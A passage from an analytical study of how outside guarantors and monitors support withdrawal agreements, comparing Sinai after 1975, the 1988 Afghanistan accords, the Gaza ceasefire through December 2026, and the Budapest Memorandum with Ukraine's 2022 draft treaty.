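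The United States used aid partly as compensation and partly as pressure. According to the Center for Israel Education, after talks on the second withdrawal failed in March 1975, Ford announced a "reassessment" of policy towards Israel, suspended economic aid and reduced arms supplies. Seventy-six senators protested, but negotiations resumed in June and produced an agreement by September. The United States then promised Israel advanced weapons, including F-16 fighters, and Egypt received a million tons of grain. Kissinger covered the grain in a separate letter because American law barred him from tying it to political conditions. After the peace treaty, Congress approved a special package of about $4.8 billion for the two countries, mostly in loans. It included $800 million to replace the Israeli air bases in Sinai with new ones in the Negev desert.

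### After Sadat

On 6 October 1981, while Israel still held the last third of Sinai, Islamist army officers and their accomplices shot Sadat dead at a military parade in Cairo. Many Israelis had seen the peace as his personal policy, and some wanted to keep the remaining land until his successor had proved himself. Hosni Mubarak promised to honour the treaty. Begin's government completed the withdrawal on schedule, after soldiers dragged protesters from the rooftops of Yamit. The MFO took up its duties at 1 p.m. on 25 April 1982.

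Israel kept only Taba, a small patch of beach near Eilat, because it and Egypt disagreed about where the border ran. They eventually took the dispute to arbitration, as the treaty allowed. The tribunal ruled for Egypt in 1988, and Israel left the following year.

A more serious test came within weeks of the handover, when Israel invaded Lebanon. That September, after Israel's Lebanese allies massacred Palestinians in two Beirut refugee districts, Egypt withdrew its ambassador. It did not send another until 1986, but it kept its army within the treaty limits. Recalling the ambassador let Mubarak punish Israel without endangering the return of Sinai.

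The two governments have also changed the limits by agreement. When Israel withdrew from Gaza in 2005, it let Egypt station 750 border guards along the Gaza border, in a zone reserved for police. After 2011 Egypt sent tanks, aircraft and thousands of troops to fight an Islamist insurgency in northern Sinai. Israel accepted most of these deployments but complained in 2012 that Egypt had moved some tanks without asking. In 2021 the two armies agreed on a larger Egyptian force near Rafah.

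This flexibility has made violations harder to define. Israel's consent was often informal and private, so outsiders cannot easily tell which Egyptian units are allowed in Sinai or for how long. Since the Gaza war began in October 2023, each government has accused the other of a breach. In May 2024, Israeli tanks occupied the Gaza side of the Egyptian border, where the treaty bans them, and Egypt objected. Israeli officials complained in 2025 that Egypt had lengthened runways in Sinai and built underground stores that could hold missiles, though they had no evidence that the stores held any. Egypt replied that its forces were protecting the border and that it had coordinated their deployment.

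Israel asked the Trump administration to press Egypt about the construction. Israel already knew about the work, so it needed American influence more than surveillance.

### Promise, monitoring and money

It is hard to know how much the promise to respond to violations achieved, because the United States never had to act on it in a serious case. According to JTA's *Israel Cautious About Reports That U.S. is Considering Guarantees to Israel* (1975), Israeli officials saw an American guarantee as a useful addition to direct commitments between Israel and Egypt, which they insisted had to be central.

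The narrower promises were more useful. The oil guarantee covered one of the losses that would be hardest for Israel to reverse, and the United States kept its promise to arrange a substitute peacekeeping force when the Security Council failed to provide one. Keeping that promise was good evidence of American reliability. But recruiting peacekeepers demanded far less than fighting Egypt would have, so it does not establish what Washington would have done if Egypt had attacked.

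Monitoring had a more regular effect. Israel's own aircraft and intelligence services would probably have noticed a large Egyptian advance without help, but American and MFO reports also gave both governments the same account from an outsider. This made it harder for either to exaggerate a small violation or deny a large one.

The United States could credibly threaten to cut aid, since doing so is much easier than going to war. The reassessment of 1975 had shown that it would do this even to Israel. Egypt, too, had no obvious alternative patron. CIA's *The Arab-Israeli Military Balance* observed that none of the countries likely to support the Arabs against Israel was supplying or advising Egypt's army when it signed the treaty. The United States therefore had influence over both sides, whereas the guarantors in some later withdrawals backed opposing sides.

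Aid alone does not explain why Egypt complied. From 2013 to 2015 the United States withheld part of its military aid after the Egyptian army overthrew an elected president. Egypt still kept to the treaty and worked more closely with Israel against the insurgents in Sinai. By then Egypt had held the peninsula for three decades and had little to gain from a war. Sadat had also wanted peace in the 1970s, but he needed the land back first, and Israel would probably not have returned all of it without American monitors, oil guarantees and aid.

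## Afghanistan in 1988 and Gaza since 2025: guarantors with ties to the parties

In Sinai the United States had influence over both Egypt and Israel, but many guarantors are close to only one side. The United States and the Soviet Union guaranteed the 1988 settlement on Afghanistan while arming opposite sides of the war there. Of the four guarantors of the October 2025 Gaza ceasefire, the United States is Israel's main arms supplier, while Qatar, Egypt and Turkey have channels to Hamas, the Islamist movement that took power in Gaza in 2007.

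Soviet troops left Afghanistan on the agreed date, but the war continued. In Gaza the heaviest fighting has stopped, but in early December 2026 Israel held more territory than the ceasefire allowed, and Hamas still had its weapons.

### The Geneva Accords

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to support its communist government against rebels known as the mujahideen. More than 100,000 eventually served there, according to the United Nations' *Afghanistan / Pakistan*. The United States, Saudi Arabia and others armed the rebels, mostly through Pakistan. UN mediators held twelve rounds of indirect talks in Geneva between 1982 and 1988. The talks were officially between Afghanistan and Pakistan, but PRIO's *The Other ‘Peace Process’ on Afghanistan* describes Washington and Moscow as the main actors behind the scenes. The mujahideen took no part and rejected the result.

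Moscow had always claimed that its army was protecting Afghanistan from foreign interference. As Country Studies' *The Geneva Accords, 1987-89* explains, the accords took this claim as their starting point: once the interference ended, the troops could go home. The United Nations' *Letter dated 22 April 1988 from the Secretary-General* (1988) reproduces the four documents, which the foreign ministers signed on 14 April:

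- Afghanistan and Pakistan promised not to interfere in each other's affairs. Among thirteen obligations, each had to stop anyone on its territory from training, arming or financing fighters against the other.
- The United States and the Soviet Union, as guarantors, promised to refrain from interference themselves and to respect the two countries' agreement.
- Afghanistan and Pakistan agreed that Afghan refugees in Pakistan could return home voluntarily.
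- A fourth agreement tied the others together and gave the dates of the Soviet withdrawal.

The Soviet withdrawal would begin on 15 May 1988. Half the troops had to be out by 15 August and the rest by 15 February 1989. Nobody had to disarm, and no outsider had to approve one stage before the next could begin. Pakistan's obligations applied in full from the first day, so on paper it had to stop helping the rebels nine months before the last Soviet soldier left.

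The guarantors' declaration committed them only to behave well themselves and to urge other states to do the same. It did not commit them to act if somebody broke the terms, so it was closer to an assurance than to the "international guarantees" in its title.

The United Nations sent an observer mission of up to 50 military officers, borrowed from its other operations. The mission had headquarters in Kabul and Islamabad with five officers each, and could call in the other 40 within about two days. The officers investigated complaints from either government, or suspicions of their own, and reported in confidence to both. The two governments then had to meet within 48 hours. The mission could suggest remedies but not impose them. It lasted until March 1990 and cost about $14 million, according to the United Nations' *Afghanistan/Pakistan* (1996).

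### The understanding on arms

Taken literally, the accords favoured Moscow, because they treated arming the rebels as interference but not arming the government in Kabul. In 1985 the State Department had been ready to accept this in return for a Soviet withdrawal, but by early 1988 opinion in Washington had hardened. That February the Senate voted unanimously against ending aid to the rebels too soon. George Shultz, the secretary of state, then proposed that both powers stop delivering weapons. The Soviet foreign minister refused, citing his country's long-standing treaties with Afghanistan.

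The United States and the Soviet Union settled on an arrangement that diplomats called *positive symmetry*, under which each could supply its own side as long as the other did. Two days before the signing, Fitzwater (1988) announced in *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* that the guarantors' obligations had to be symmetrical and that the Soviets understood this. At the signing, the United States declared that it kept the right to give military aid to parties in Afghanistan but would show restraint if the Soviet Union did.

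The Soviet Union disagreed. In its own statement, it said that the accords did not permit support for groups fighting a neighbouring government and that it would fulfil its treaty obligations to Afghanistan. The Secretary-General sent both statements to the Security Council along with the accords. Moscow had not endorsed the American interpretation, but it signed knowing what Washington intended to do.

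American weapons could reach the rebels only through Pakistan, which had just promised to stop such shipments. Shultz later recalled hearing Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, tell Ronald Reagan that Pakistan would lie about the shipments, as it had for eight years.

### Soviet troops leave and the war goes on

Half the Soviet troops had left by mid-August 1988. In November Moscow suspended the withdrawal, blaming rebel attacks and Pakistani violations, and sent Scud missiles to Afghanistan. But the withdrawal resumed, and the last units crossed the border bridge into Soviet Uzbekistan on 15 February 1989, the deadline. UN officers posted at two border crossings and an air base watched the troops leave.

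Moscow probably kept to the timetable because it wanted to leave. Mikhail Gorbachev had been looking for a way out for years, and the war had killed about 15,000 Soviet soldiers. The accords let him present the retreat as the result of a settlement.

The promise of non-interference failed from the start. Afghanistan complained of arms depots and training camps in Pakistan, and Pakistan complained of air raids and shelling from Afghanistan. UN teams had to cover rough, dangerous country and often heard of incidents long after they happened. Better observers would have helped little, since both guarantors already knew about the arms supplies and had agreed to tolerate them. In the earlier inequality, *p* was close to one and *L* was close to zero.

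After the withdrawal, the Soviet Union sent Kabul weapons, fuel and food that American officials valued at up to $300 million a month. The CIA continued to supply the rebels, who attacked the eastern city of Jalalabad in March 1989 and failed to take it. President Najibullah's government, which many Western officials had expected to fall within months, held out for three years.

In September 1991, after the failed coup in Moscow, the two powers agreed to stop all arms deliveries on 1 January 1992. This hurt the government much more than the rebels, who had stockpiles and other donors. Soviet fuel and money also ran out as the Soviet Union broke up. A militia commander whom Najibullah could no longer pay changed sides, and the government collapsed in April 1992. The rebel factions then fought one another for Kabul until the Taliban captured it in 1996.

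A halt to arms supplies in 1988 might have led to a negotiated government, as some of the UN mediators hoped, or only to an earlier collapse. The arms were not the only cause of the war, and the accords did not set out who should govern Afghanistan. But the accords got the Soviet army out, which was the only thing Washington and Moscow both wanted.

### Who stands behind the Gaza ceasefire

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel's assault on Gaza has since killed at least 74,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's Health Ministry. On 29 September 2025 President Donald Trump published a 20-point plan to end the war.

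On 9 October, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, Israel and Hamas accepted a short document on the first steps. Representatives of both signed it, as did the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, and officials from the Arab mediators (Center for Israel Education, 2025). The document (given in Italian in Astrid's *Implementation steps for president Trump’s proposal*) provided for a task force from the United States, Qatar, Egypt, Turkey and other countries to follow its implementation. The ceasefire took effect the next day.

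On 13 October the leaders of the United States, Egypt, Qatar and Turkey signed a separate declaration, the *Trump Declaration for Enduring Peace and Prosperity* (Trump, Elsisi and colleagues, 2025). They promised to implement the agreement together but did not say what they would do about a violation. Neither Israel nor Hamas signed the declaration. Chatham House's *Trump’s Gaza plan is still not a complete peace settlement* finds no hard substance in it, and notes Hamas's claim that Trump gave the group additional spoken assurances that Israel would not resume the war.

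Point 14 of the 20-point plan provides for "regional partners" to guarantee that Hamas and the other armed groups meet their obligations. No point provides a similar guarantee of Israel's compliance, so Hamas must rely on Trump's word that Israel will comply.

### Withdrawal tied to disarmament

The plan set out an Israeli withdrawal in stages. Israeli troops would immediately pull back to a "yellow line", leaving them in control of about 53 per cent of Gaza. A map issued with the plan showed later withdrawals that would reduce this share to about 40 per cent and then 15 per cent, a security perimeter along the border. The later withdrawals had no dates.

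The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* endorsed the plan on 17 November. It welcomed a Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, to oversee Gaza while a committee of Palestinian technocrats runs the territory day to day. It also authorised an International Stabilization Force (ISF) to secure the territory and ensure that it was demilitarised. The mandates of the Board and the ISF expire at the end of 2027.

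As this force takes control, the Israeli army is supposed to withdraw according to "standards, milestones, and timeframes linked to demilitarization". The Israeli army, the ISF, the guarantors and the United States must agree on them. Hamas has no say in them, and Israel can delay its own withdrawal by not agreeing.

Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Russia abstained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025), China's representative complained that the text was vague about the force's structure, membership and duties. Russia's representative warned that the resolution could make the force a party to the conflict, and claimed that none of the countries that might send troops had agreed to that.

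NPR's *Could international troops be sent to Gaza?* (December 2025) reported that many countries were refusing to send soldiers to confront Hamas. Turkey's foreign minister wanted peacekeepers stationed between Israel and Hamas, and Egypt's wanted a force to monitor the ceasefire. Israel objected to any Turkish troops because it thought Turkey too sympathetic to Hamas. Qatar, whose spokesman told NPR that "sequencing is the issue", was urging Israel and Hamas to take their steps at the same time.

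### The roadmap of 2026

The Board of Peace tried to solve this problem with a 15-point roadmap. Its envoy for Gaza, the Bulgarian diplomat Nickolay Mladenov, published the main elements in May 2026. Ynetnews' *15-point Gaza roadmap unveiled at UN, sparking clash over Hamas disarmament* reports that he drew up the roadmap with the four guarantors, using comments from Palestinian factions. Each step by one side would require a step by the other. An Implementation Verification Committee, named in Israel National News' *Board of Peace head unveils 15-point Gaza roadmap*, would check each stage before the next began. Mladenov said the process could not rely on promises because trust between Israelis and Palestinians was "effectively non-existent".

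i24NEWS's *Board of Peace Gaza chief published roadmap for Gaza peace plan* sets out the details. Both sides would first have to complete the obligations left over from the start of the ceasefire, such as those on aid, fuel and border crossings. Armed groups would then give their weapons to the Palestinian committee, not to Israel, while international monitors watched. The committee would deal with personal weapons more slowly, through licences and buy-back payments. Mladenov had already told the Security Council in March that rockets, explosives, assault rifles and tunnels would come first, according to JNS's *Mladenov lays out framework for Trump’s Gaza peace plan progression*.

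On 30 July Hamas and other factions accepted the roadmap, and Trump called it a historic agreement. The parties still disagreed about whether disarmament or Israeli withdrawal came first. The American Conservative's *The Board of Peace’s New Gaza Deal Faces Major Hurdles* reports that a Hamas negotiator, Ghazi Hamad, ruled out any disarmament until Israel had returned to the yellow line. By then Israel held about 64 per cent of Gaza. Mladenov told an Israeli television channel that verified disarmament would come before any Israeli withdrawal, according to ANI's *Mladenov* (2026). He may have meant only the later withdrawals, since the roadmap required both sides to complete their existing obligations first.

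Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected the roadmap on 9 August. He insisted that Hamas disarm completely before any withdrawal.

### The position in early December 2026

Mladenov reported to the Security Council on 30 November, and the commander of the stabilisation force, the American general Jasper Jeffers, briefed reporters three days later. By their accounts and other reports from that week, the main provisions stood as follows:

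| Provision | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Return of hostages | All returned, though recovering some of the bodies took months |
| First Israeli withdrawal | Carried out in October 2025, but Israel later advanced and holds about two-thirds of Gaza |
| End of military operations | No return to full-scale war, but Israeli strikes continue daily |
| Humanitarian aid | More is arriving, but the parties dispute who is to blame for shortages |
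| Palestinian committee | Formed in January 2026 but still outside Gaza |
| Stabilisation force | None deployed, and up to 500 troops due within 60 days |
| Hamas's disarmament | Promised in July 2026 but not begun |
| Further Israeli withdrawals | None |

The planned force is much larger than the first contingent, with a target of 20,000 foreign soldiers and 12,000 Palestinian police, according to Soha's *Israel*, a Vietnamese news report. Jeffers did not name the countries that would send the first troops. The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* lists formal agreements with Morocco, Kosovo and Albania, while Israel's foreign minister expected soldiers from Morocco and Uganda.

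Israel had approved this small deployment on 29 November, after months of American pressure. Its security cabinet had reportedly approved one in July, but Netanyahu suspended it when far-right ministers objected. Arab News' *Who will really govern Gaza as Israel clears limited multinational force?* reports that Mladenov wrote to Netanyahu on 24 November, threatening that the Board would give up its mandate if Israel did not keep its commitments. Netanyahu was then leading a caretaker government after an inconclusive election in October.

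The Israeli government says the force's only mission is to disarm Hamas, although the Security Council also assigned it to protect civilians, secure the borders and train police. Jeffers has not explained how the force would get Hamas to disarm. A reporter asked him when Hamas would begin to hand over its weapons, and he replied, "First things first", according to JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*.

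### Claims of violation

Israel and Hamas blame each other. Israel's foreign ministry calls Hamas the only obstacle to progress and accuses it of breaking the agreement. Israel will not allow reconstruction until Hamas has disarmed and all of Gaza is demilitarised. Hamas replies that Israel has continued its attacks, advanced past the ceasefire line, restricted aid and kept the Palestinian committee out. A Hamas spokesman says in Yeni Şafak's *Hamas says Israel's ISF approval must not distract from ceasefire* that the group still accepts the roadmap on weapons. Gaza's Health Ministry counts more than 1,700 Palestinians killed in Israeli attacks since the ceasefire began. Five Israeli soldiers have died in Gaza in the same period.

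Mladenov has faulted both Hamas and Israel. In May the Board named Hamas's refusal to disarm as the main obstacle. In November, after Hamas had accepted the roadmap, he told the Security Council that Israel had only partly met its commitments, including the one to end military operations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reports that he also told Hamas to stop all militant activity and to leave hospitals and other civilian sites.

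The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, was harsher on Hamas, calling it unacceptable that the group was still armed four months after promising to disarm. But he asked Israel to let the committee into Gaza, help set up the police, keep supplies moving and settle a timetable, as dnoticias.pt's *EUA instam Israel a cumprir compromissos do acordo para Gaza* (2026) reports.

The other guarantors have been more critical of Israel. Egypt's foreign minister said in December 2025 that Israel was violating the ceasefire every day, and Qatar and Egypt feared that Israeli attacks would destroy the truce. Turkey's foreign minister argued that the ISF should not have to finish what the Israeli army had failed to do. These complaints are a year old and came before Hamas agreed to disarm, so they may not fully reflect the three governments' current views.

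### A date or a condition

A deadline for withdrawal is easy to check. On 15 February 1989 anybody could see whether the Soviet army was still in Afghanistan, and no committee had to certify that the country was safe to leave. But the Soviet Union had no guarantee that its ally would survive. If withdrawal instead depends on a condition, the withdrawing side has more protection because it can stay until the danger has passed, but it also has a reason to conclude that the danger remains.

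The Gaza plan used both fixed dates and milestones. Its first stage had short deadlines and results that outsiders could easily check, such as a line on a map and the return of the hostages within 72 hours. Israel and Hamas carried out most of this stage within days. Progress stopped at the provisions that depended on milestones still to be agreed. This is only weak evidence that dates work better, because the first stage also contained what each side wanted most urgently.

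Disarmament is also much harder to certify than withdrawal. There is no agreed list of Hamas's weapons, so monitors could count the rifles it handed over but not those it kept. Rockets and large tunnels would be easier to track. If Israel insists on complete disarmament, someone will have to prove that nothing remains hidden, which inspectors struggled to do even in defeated Iraq.

Israel's army could return to any part of Gaza within days, while Hamas could not quickly replace its rockets and tunnels under a blockade. Hamas therefore has reason to want Israel to withdraw first. In Sinai, by contrast, Israel was the side that withdrew, and its concessions were harder to reverse than Egypt's.

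Israel has its own reasons for distrust. Western officials believe Hamas has recruited thousands of fighters since the war reduced its ranks. Israel's UN ambassador, Danny Danon, argues that peacekeepers in southern Lebanon created a false sense of stability while the militia Hezbollah built tunnels and stored weapons, according to JNS's *Board of Peace rep praises latest Gaza developments*. After that experience, Israel is unlikely to accept an outsider's certification easily.

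The roadmap's small, matching steps respond sensibly to both fears because neither side would have to give up everything at once. But nobody can tell whether the plan works until someone takes the first step. Fixed dates might not have helped, because Israel would probably have refused them. Gorbachev wanted to leave Afghanistan, whereas members of Netanyahu's government have called for new Israeli outposts on Gaza's border. The withdrawing power's wishes probably mattered more than the form of the timetable in both cases.

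### Influence over one side only

Guarantors with influence over different parties could in principle divide the work, with each keeping its own side to the terms. The Soviet Union and the United States had such influence in Afghanistan. Najibullah's government depended on Soviet supplies and fell within months of losing them. Washington had less control over the rebels, who had other donors and often took direction from Pakistan's intelligence service, but it could have reduced their supplies. Neither power would restrain its own side unless the other did the same. By the time both sides were restrained in 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Kabul had lost its only serious backer.

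In Gaza the guarantors have obtained a modest concession from each side, but neither concession has yet changed who controls any part of the territory. After avoiding serious talks for months, Hamas promised to disarm as a result of mediation that included Qatar, Egypt and Turkey. Israel admitted a few hundred foreign soldiers under American pressure.

It is uncertain how much further the guarantors will go. As far as is publicly known, Washington has relied on private warnings and public appeals and has not held back arms the way it did in 1975. Mladenov's threat to give up the Board's mandate may have been weaker than it sounded, since two Israeli ministers had asked in August for a new vote on the Board. Qatar and Turkey can press Hamas's leaders abroad, but the commanders in Gaza, who have the weapons, may not obey those leaders.

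A guarantor also tends to see the other side's breaches more readily than those of its own side. Waltz's criticism of Israel is a partial exception, and it carried more weight because it came from Israel's closest ally. In Geneva the guarantors did not have to judge breaches, because each had already excused its own.

These conclusions about Gaza are provisional because the ceasefire is fourteen months old, Israel has no settled government, and no stage of the roadmap has begun. The first foreign troops are due in Rafah by early February 2027. They will operate in an area Israel already controls, where its army has helped destroy nearly all the tunnels, so their arrival will do little to test whether Hamas will disarm.

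## The Budapest Memorandum and the search for guarantees for Ukraine

Ukraine gave up a nuclear arsenal in the 1990s in return for reactor fuel, money and written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Outsiders could check that the weapons were gone, but nobody had promised to defend Ukraine if the assurances were broken. Russia broke them in 2014 and again in 2022, and Ukraine has since sought a guarantee that other states would enforce.

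### What Ukraine held and what it controlled

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011) counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 long-range bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. There were also some 2,500 tactical warheads, which were withdrawn in 1991–1992.

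Ukraine had custody of the strategic weapons but could not fire them. Commanders in Moscow kept the launch codes, and coded locks protected the warheads against unauthorised use. The Ukrainian government paid and housed the missile crews, many of whom had sworn allegiance to it, and it could probably have prevented a launch from its territory. The warheads also needed regular servicing, which Russian specialists provided.

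Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that the country would not keep nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was also arguing with Russia about Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and many Russians found it hard to accept Ukraine as a separate country. According to Pifer, a US diplomat at the time, the Ukrainian government wanted four questions answered before it gave up the weapons: who would pay for the uranium in the warheads, who would pay for scrapping the missiles and silos, how and where the scrapping would happen, and what would protect Ukraine afterwards. One speaker at a Brookings panel discussion (2014) said that some Ukrainians would call the last question the most important.

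The United States wanted the weapons moved to Russia so that the Soviet collapse would not create new nuclear powers. Russia had also refused to bring the START I treaty into force until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. In September 1993 the Russian and Ukrainian presidents seemed to reach a settlement on their own, but it collapsed almost at once, and the United States began to mediate.

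### Warheads in exchange for fuel

Presidents Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk signed a deal in Moscow on 14 January 1994. The *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) and its annex dealt with the practical questions in detail:

- Within ten months, Russia would supply reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, as a first payment for the highly enriched uranium in the warheads.
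- By the same date, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia, where Ukrainian observers would watch workers take them apart.
- The United States would advance Russia $60 million towards the cost, out of what it owed for a separate purchase of uranium.
- The United States would also give Ukraine at least $175 million to help it dismantle its nuclear forces.

Deseret News' *3-way pact sets stage for Ukraine disarmament* reported that the uranium might eventually earn $1 billion.

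This part of the bargain protected both sides, because Ukraine could keep its remaining warheads if the fuel stopped arriving, and Russia could withhold the fuel if the warheads stopped. The three governments privately agreed to remove all the warheads within 28 and a half months, and the last of them left by 1 June 1996, on schedule. Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in 2001. Under START I, American inspectors could check the destruction of silos and bombers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored Ukraine's civilian nuclear industry.

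Some of the equipment still had value, and in 1999 Ukraine agreed to give Russia eleven of the bombers and 575 cruise missiles to pay off part of a gas debt.

### Six commitments and one procedure

The answer to the fourth question came in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT. In the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), Russia, the United States and Britain promised to:

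1. respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
2. refrain from threatening or using force against it, and never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows;
3. refrain from economic pressure meant to bend Ukraine to their own interests;
4. seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
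5. not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacks them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
6. consult, together with Ukraine, if a question arises about these commitments.

In the first five points, the three powers only "reaffirm" commitments, most of which they had already made in the UN Charter, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 or statements to all NPT members without nuclear weapons. These five points also appear in the January statement, so the duty to consult was the main addition Ukraine gained over the next eleven months. It was the only procedure open to Ukraine if Russia attacked with conventional weapons. The memorandum sets no deadline for consultations, names no body to rule on a breach and provides no penalty.

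*A Hidden History of Diplomacy That Came Up Short*, an article by the political scientist Samuel Charap and the historian Sergey Radchenko reprinted by New Kontinent, explains that the Budapest Memorandum obliged its signatories only to call a meeting of the Security Council if Ukraine was attacked. The memorandum's text limits even that duty to cases involving nuclear weapons. Russia could also veto anything the Council proposed.

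Ukrainian negotiators had asked for guarantees, but the Americans insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text because "guarantee" suggested the kind of commitment they had made to their NATO allies. They also wanted to avoid a treaty that would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Russian and Ukrainian versions, which are equally valid, use a word that normally means "guarantees". Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that France and China later gave Ukraine similar assurances separately.

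### What the signatories did in 2014 and 2022

Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament on 27 February 2014, and Russia annexed the peninsula less than three weeks later. Ukraine asked for consultations under the memorandum, and on 5 March its foreign minister met his American and British counterparts in Paris. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, was in the city but did not attend. The day before, President Vladimir Putin had suggested that Ukraine's recent revolution had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russian officials later ignored the memorandum's first three commitments and claimed that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

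The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent non-lethal equipment. The first American anti-tank missiles did not arrive until 2018, four years after Russia began fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014, but this gave Ukraine no new means of enforcing it.

On 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on the border, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, again called for consultations under the memorandum. If they failed, he said, Ukraine would have reason to doubt the whole package of decisions made in 1994. Russia invaded five days later, and the next day it vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the attack. Britain and the United States then supplied weapons, training and intelligence, and American military aid alone reached about $66 billion by January 2025. Neither country would enforce a no-fly zone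 or send troops to fight.

Better verification would not have helped Ukraine. In the earlier inequality, *p* was one and *D* was close to zero, because the whole world could see Russian tanks crossing the border. The memorandum added nothing to *G*. Russia had to fear only the Ukrainian army and a Western response of unknown size, and both proved weak in 2014.

Whether the memorandum failed depends on the signatory. Russia plainly broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, which was still a promise without an enforcement clause. The United States and Britain kept to the text, and their aid from 2022 went far beyond it. The United States had also been open about the document's status. In 2013 its embassy in Minsk said that a parallel memorandum with Belarus was not legally binding, though the United States took the commitments seriously. But Ukrainians had some reason to expect more from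 the Americans, who had told them privately that the United States would respond if Russia violated its assurances.

The deal did bring Ukraine other benefits. By the end of the 1990s it was among the largest recipients of American aid, and in 1997 it signed a partnership with NATO. Pifer considered the process a success, but he wrote that three years before Russia took Crimea.

### Whether Ukraine could have kept a deterrent

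The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. He thought it could not hold off Russia with conventional forces, and that no other state would give it a meaningful guarantee. His prediction about guarantees has held up well, but it does not show that Ukraine had a usable alternative to giving up the weapons.

Ukraine did have unusual advantages, including factories that had built some of the missiles, a firm in Kharkiv that made guidance systems, and capable nuclear physicists. Given time, its engineers might have bypassed the locks or made new warheads from the uranium and plutonium in the old ones. But Ukraine had no plant for enriching uranium, no warhead factory and nowhere to test a bomb. Soviet designers had built the intercontinental missiles to reach the United States, so the missiles could not easily hit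 targets in western Russia. The bombers and their cruise missiles would probably have been more useful.

Ukraine would have been in the greatest danger before the arsenal was ready. Russian officers and technicians on the bases would have noticed any attempt to take control of the weapons long before Ukraine could fire a missile, and Russia would have had strong reason to stop it. The United States and Europe would have withheld aid from Ukraine, where consumer prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993. Ukraine therefore had no working deterrent in 1994 and could have acquired one only at great risk, though it might have had one by 2014 if it had survived the first few years.

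Ukraine gave up the option of trying to make the weapons usable, and even an arsenal that might not have worked could have made Russia more cautious. The weapons were certainly useful in bargaining. Pifer thinks that Washington's early preoccupation with them may have made them more valuable to some Ukrainians. In 1994 the Ukrainian government could get fuel, money and assurances in exchange for them, and another year's delay would have prolonged its isolation without making the weapons usable.

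### The draft treaty of 2022

Russian and Ukrainian negotiators first met on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion. Ukraine was willing to give up its hope of joining NATO, but on 14 March Zelensky called for guarantees that would not be "like the Budapest ones". The negotiators agreed on a framework in Istanbul on 29 March and turned it into a draft treaty over the next two weeks. Ukraine would become permanently neutral, without foreign bases, and outside powers would defend it against attack.

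Russia itself would be a guarantor. The Ukrainians reasoned that by signing, Moscow would accept in advance that the others would fight it if it invaded again. Yamazoe (2025), in *Documents from the 2022 Russia-Ukraine Ceasefire Consultations*, compares the Istanbul text, known as the communiqué, with the draft of 15 April. The two texts differed most on the following points:

| | Communiqué of 29 March | Russia's position in the draft of 15 April |
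|---|---|---|
| Guarantors | The five permanent members of the Security Council, with Turkey, Germany, Canada, Italy, Poland and Israel as other candidates | The five permanent members, with room for others |
| Decision to act | Each guarantor helps after urgent consultations | Each guarantor helps after all of them have agreed |
| Form of help | Closing the airspace, supplying weapons, using armed force | Russia wanted to delete the first two |
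| Areas left out | Crimea and parts of Donetsk and Luhansk | Crimea and areas marked on a map |
| Ukraine's forces | No limits stated | At most 85,000 troops and 342 tanks |

Ukraine was prepared to accept limits of 250,000 troops and 800 tanks. It would also have left Russia occupying some territory, but would not have recognised Russian sovereignty there.

The requirement for unanimous agreement would have let Russia attack and then block the other guarantors from responding. It was not in the draft of 12 April, according to Charap and Radchenko, and the Ukrainians rejected it. One of their negotiators told Kramer, Barnes and colleagues that after this change "we had no interest in continuing the talks" (*What Ukraine and Russia wanted to sign in Istanbul in 2022*). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia's myth of agreements with Ukraine* adds that Ukraine had wanted each guarantor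 to be free to act alone if consultations failed. The *Fact Sheet* from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, points out that Russia's terms would have given China a veto too.

Besides protecting its freedom to attack, Moscow may have feared that if each guarantor could decide for itself that Russia had committed aggression, the United States might treat a disputed border incident as grounds for war. Any guarantee against one of its own guarantors has this problem. Requiring unanimity removes it but makes the guarantee useless, because the accused guarantor can veto a response. The guarantors could instead have let a majority decide, or asked an outside body to establish the facts.

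Russia also objected that Ukraine's draft of 6 April required only a majority of the guarantors to consent to foreign military exercises in Ukraine. Russia believed the communiqué required all of them to consent, which would have given it a veto. The National Interest's *Reconstructing the Istanbul Accords* cites this dispute as one reason to think the two sides were never close to a settlement. Oleksandr Chalyi, one of the Ukrainian negotiators, later said they had been very close to one in mid-April.

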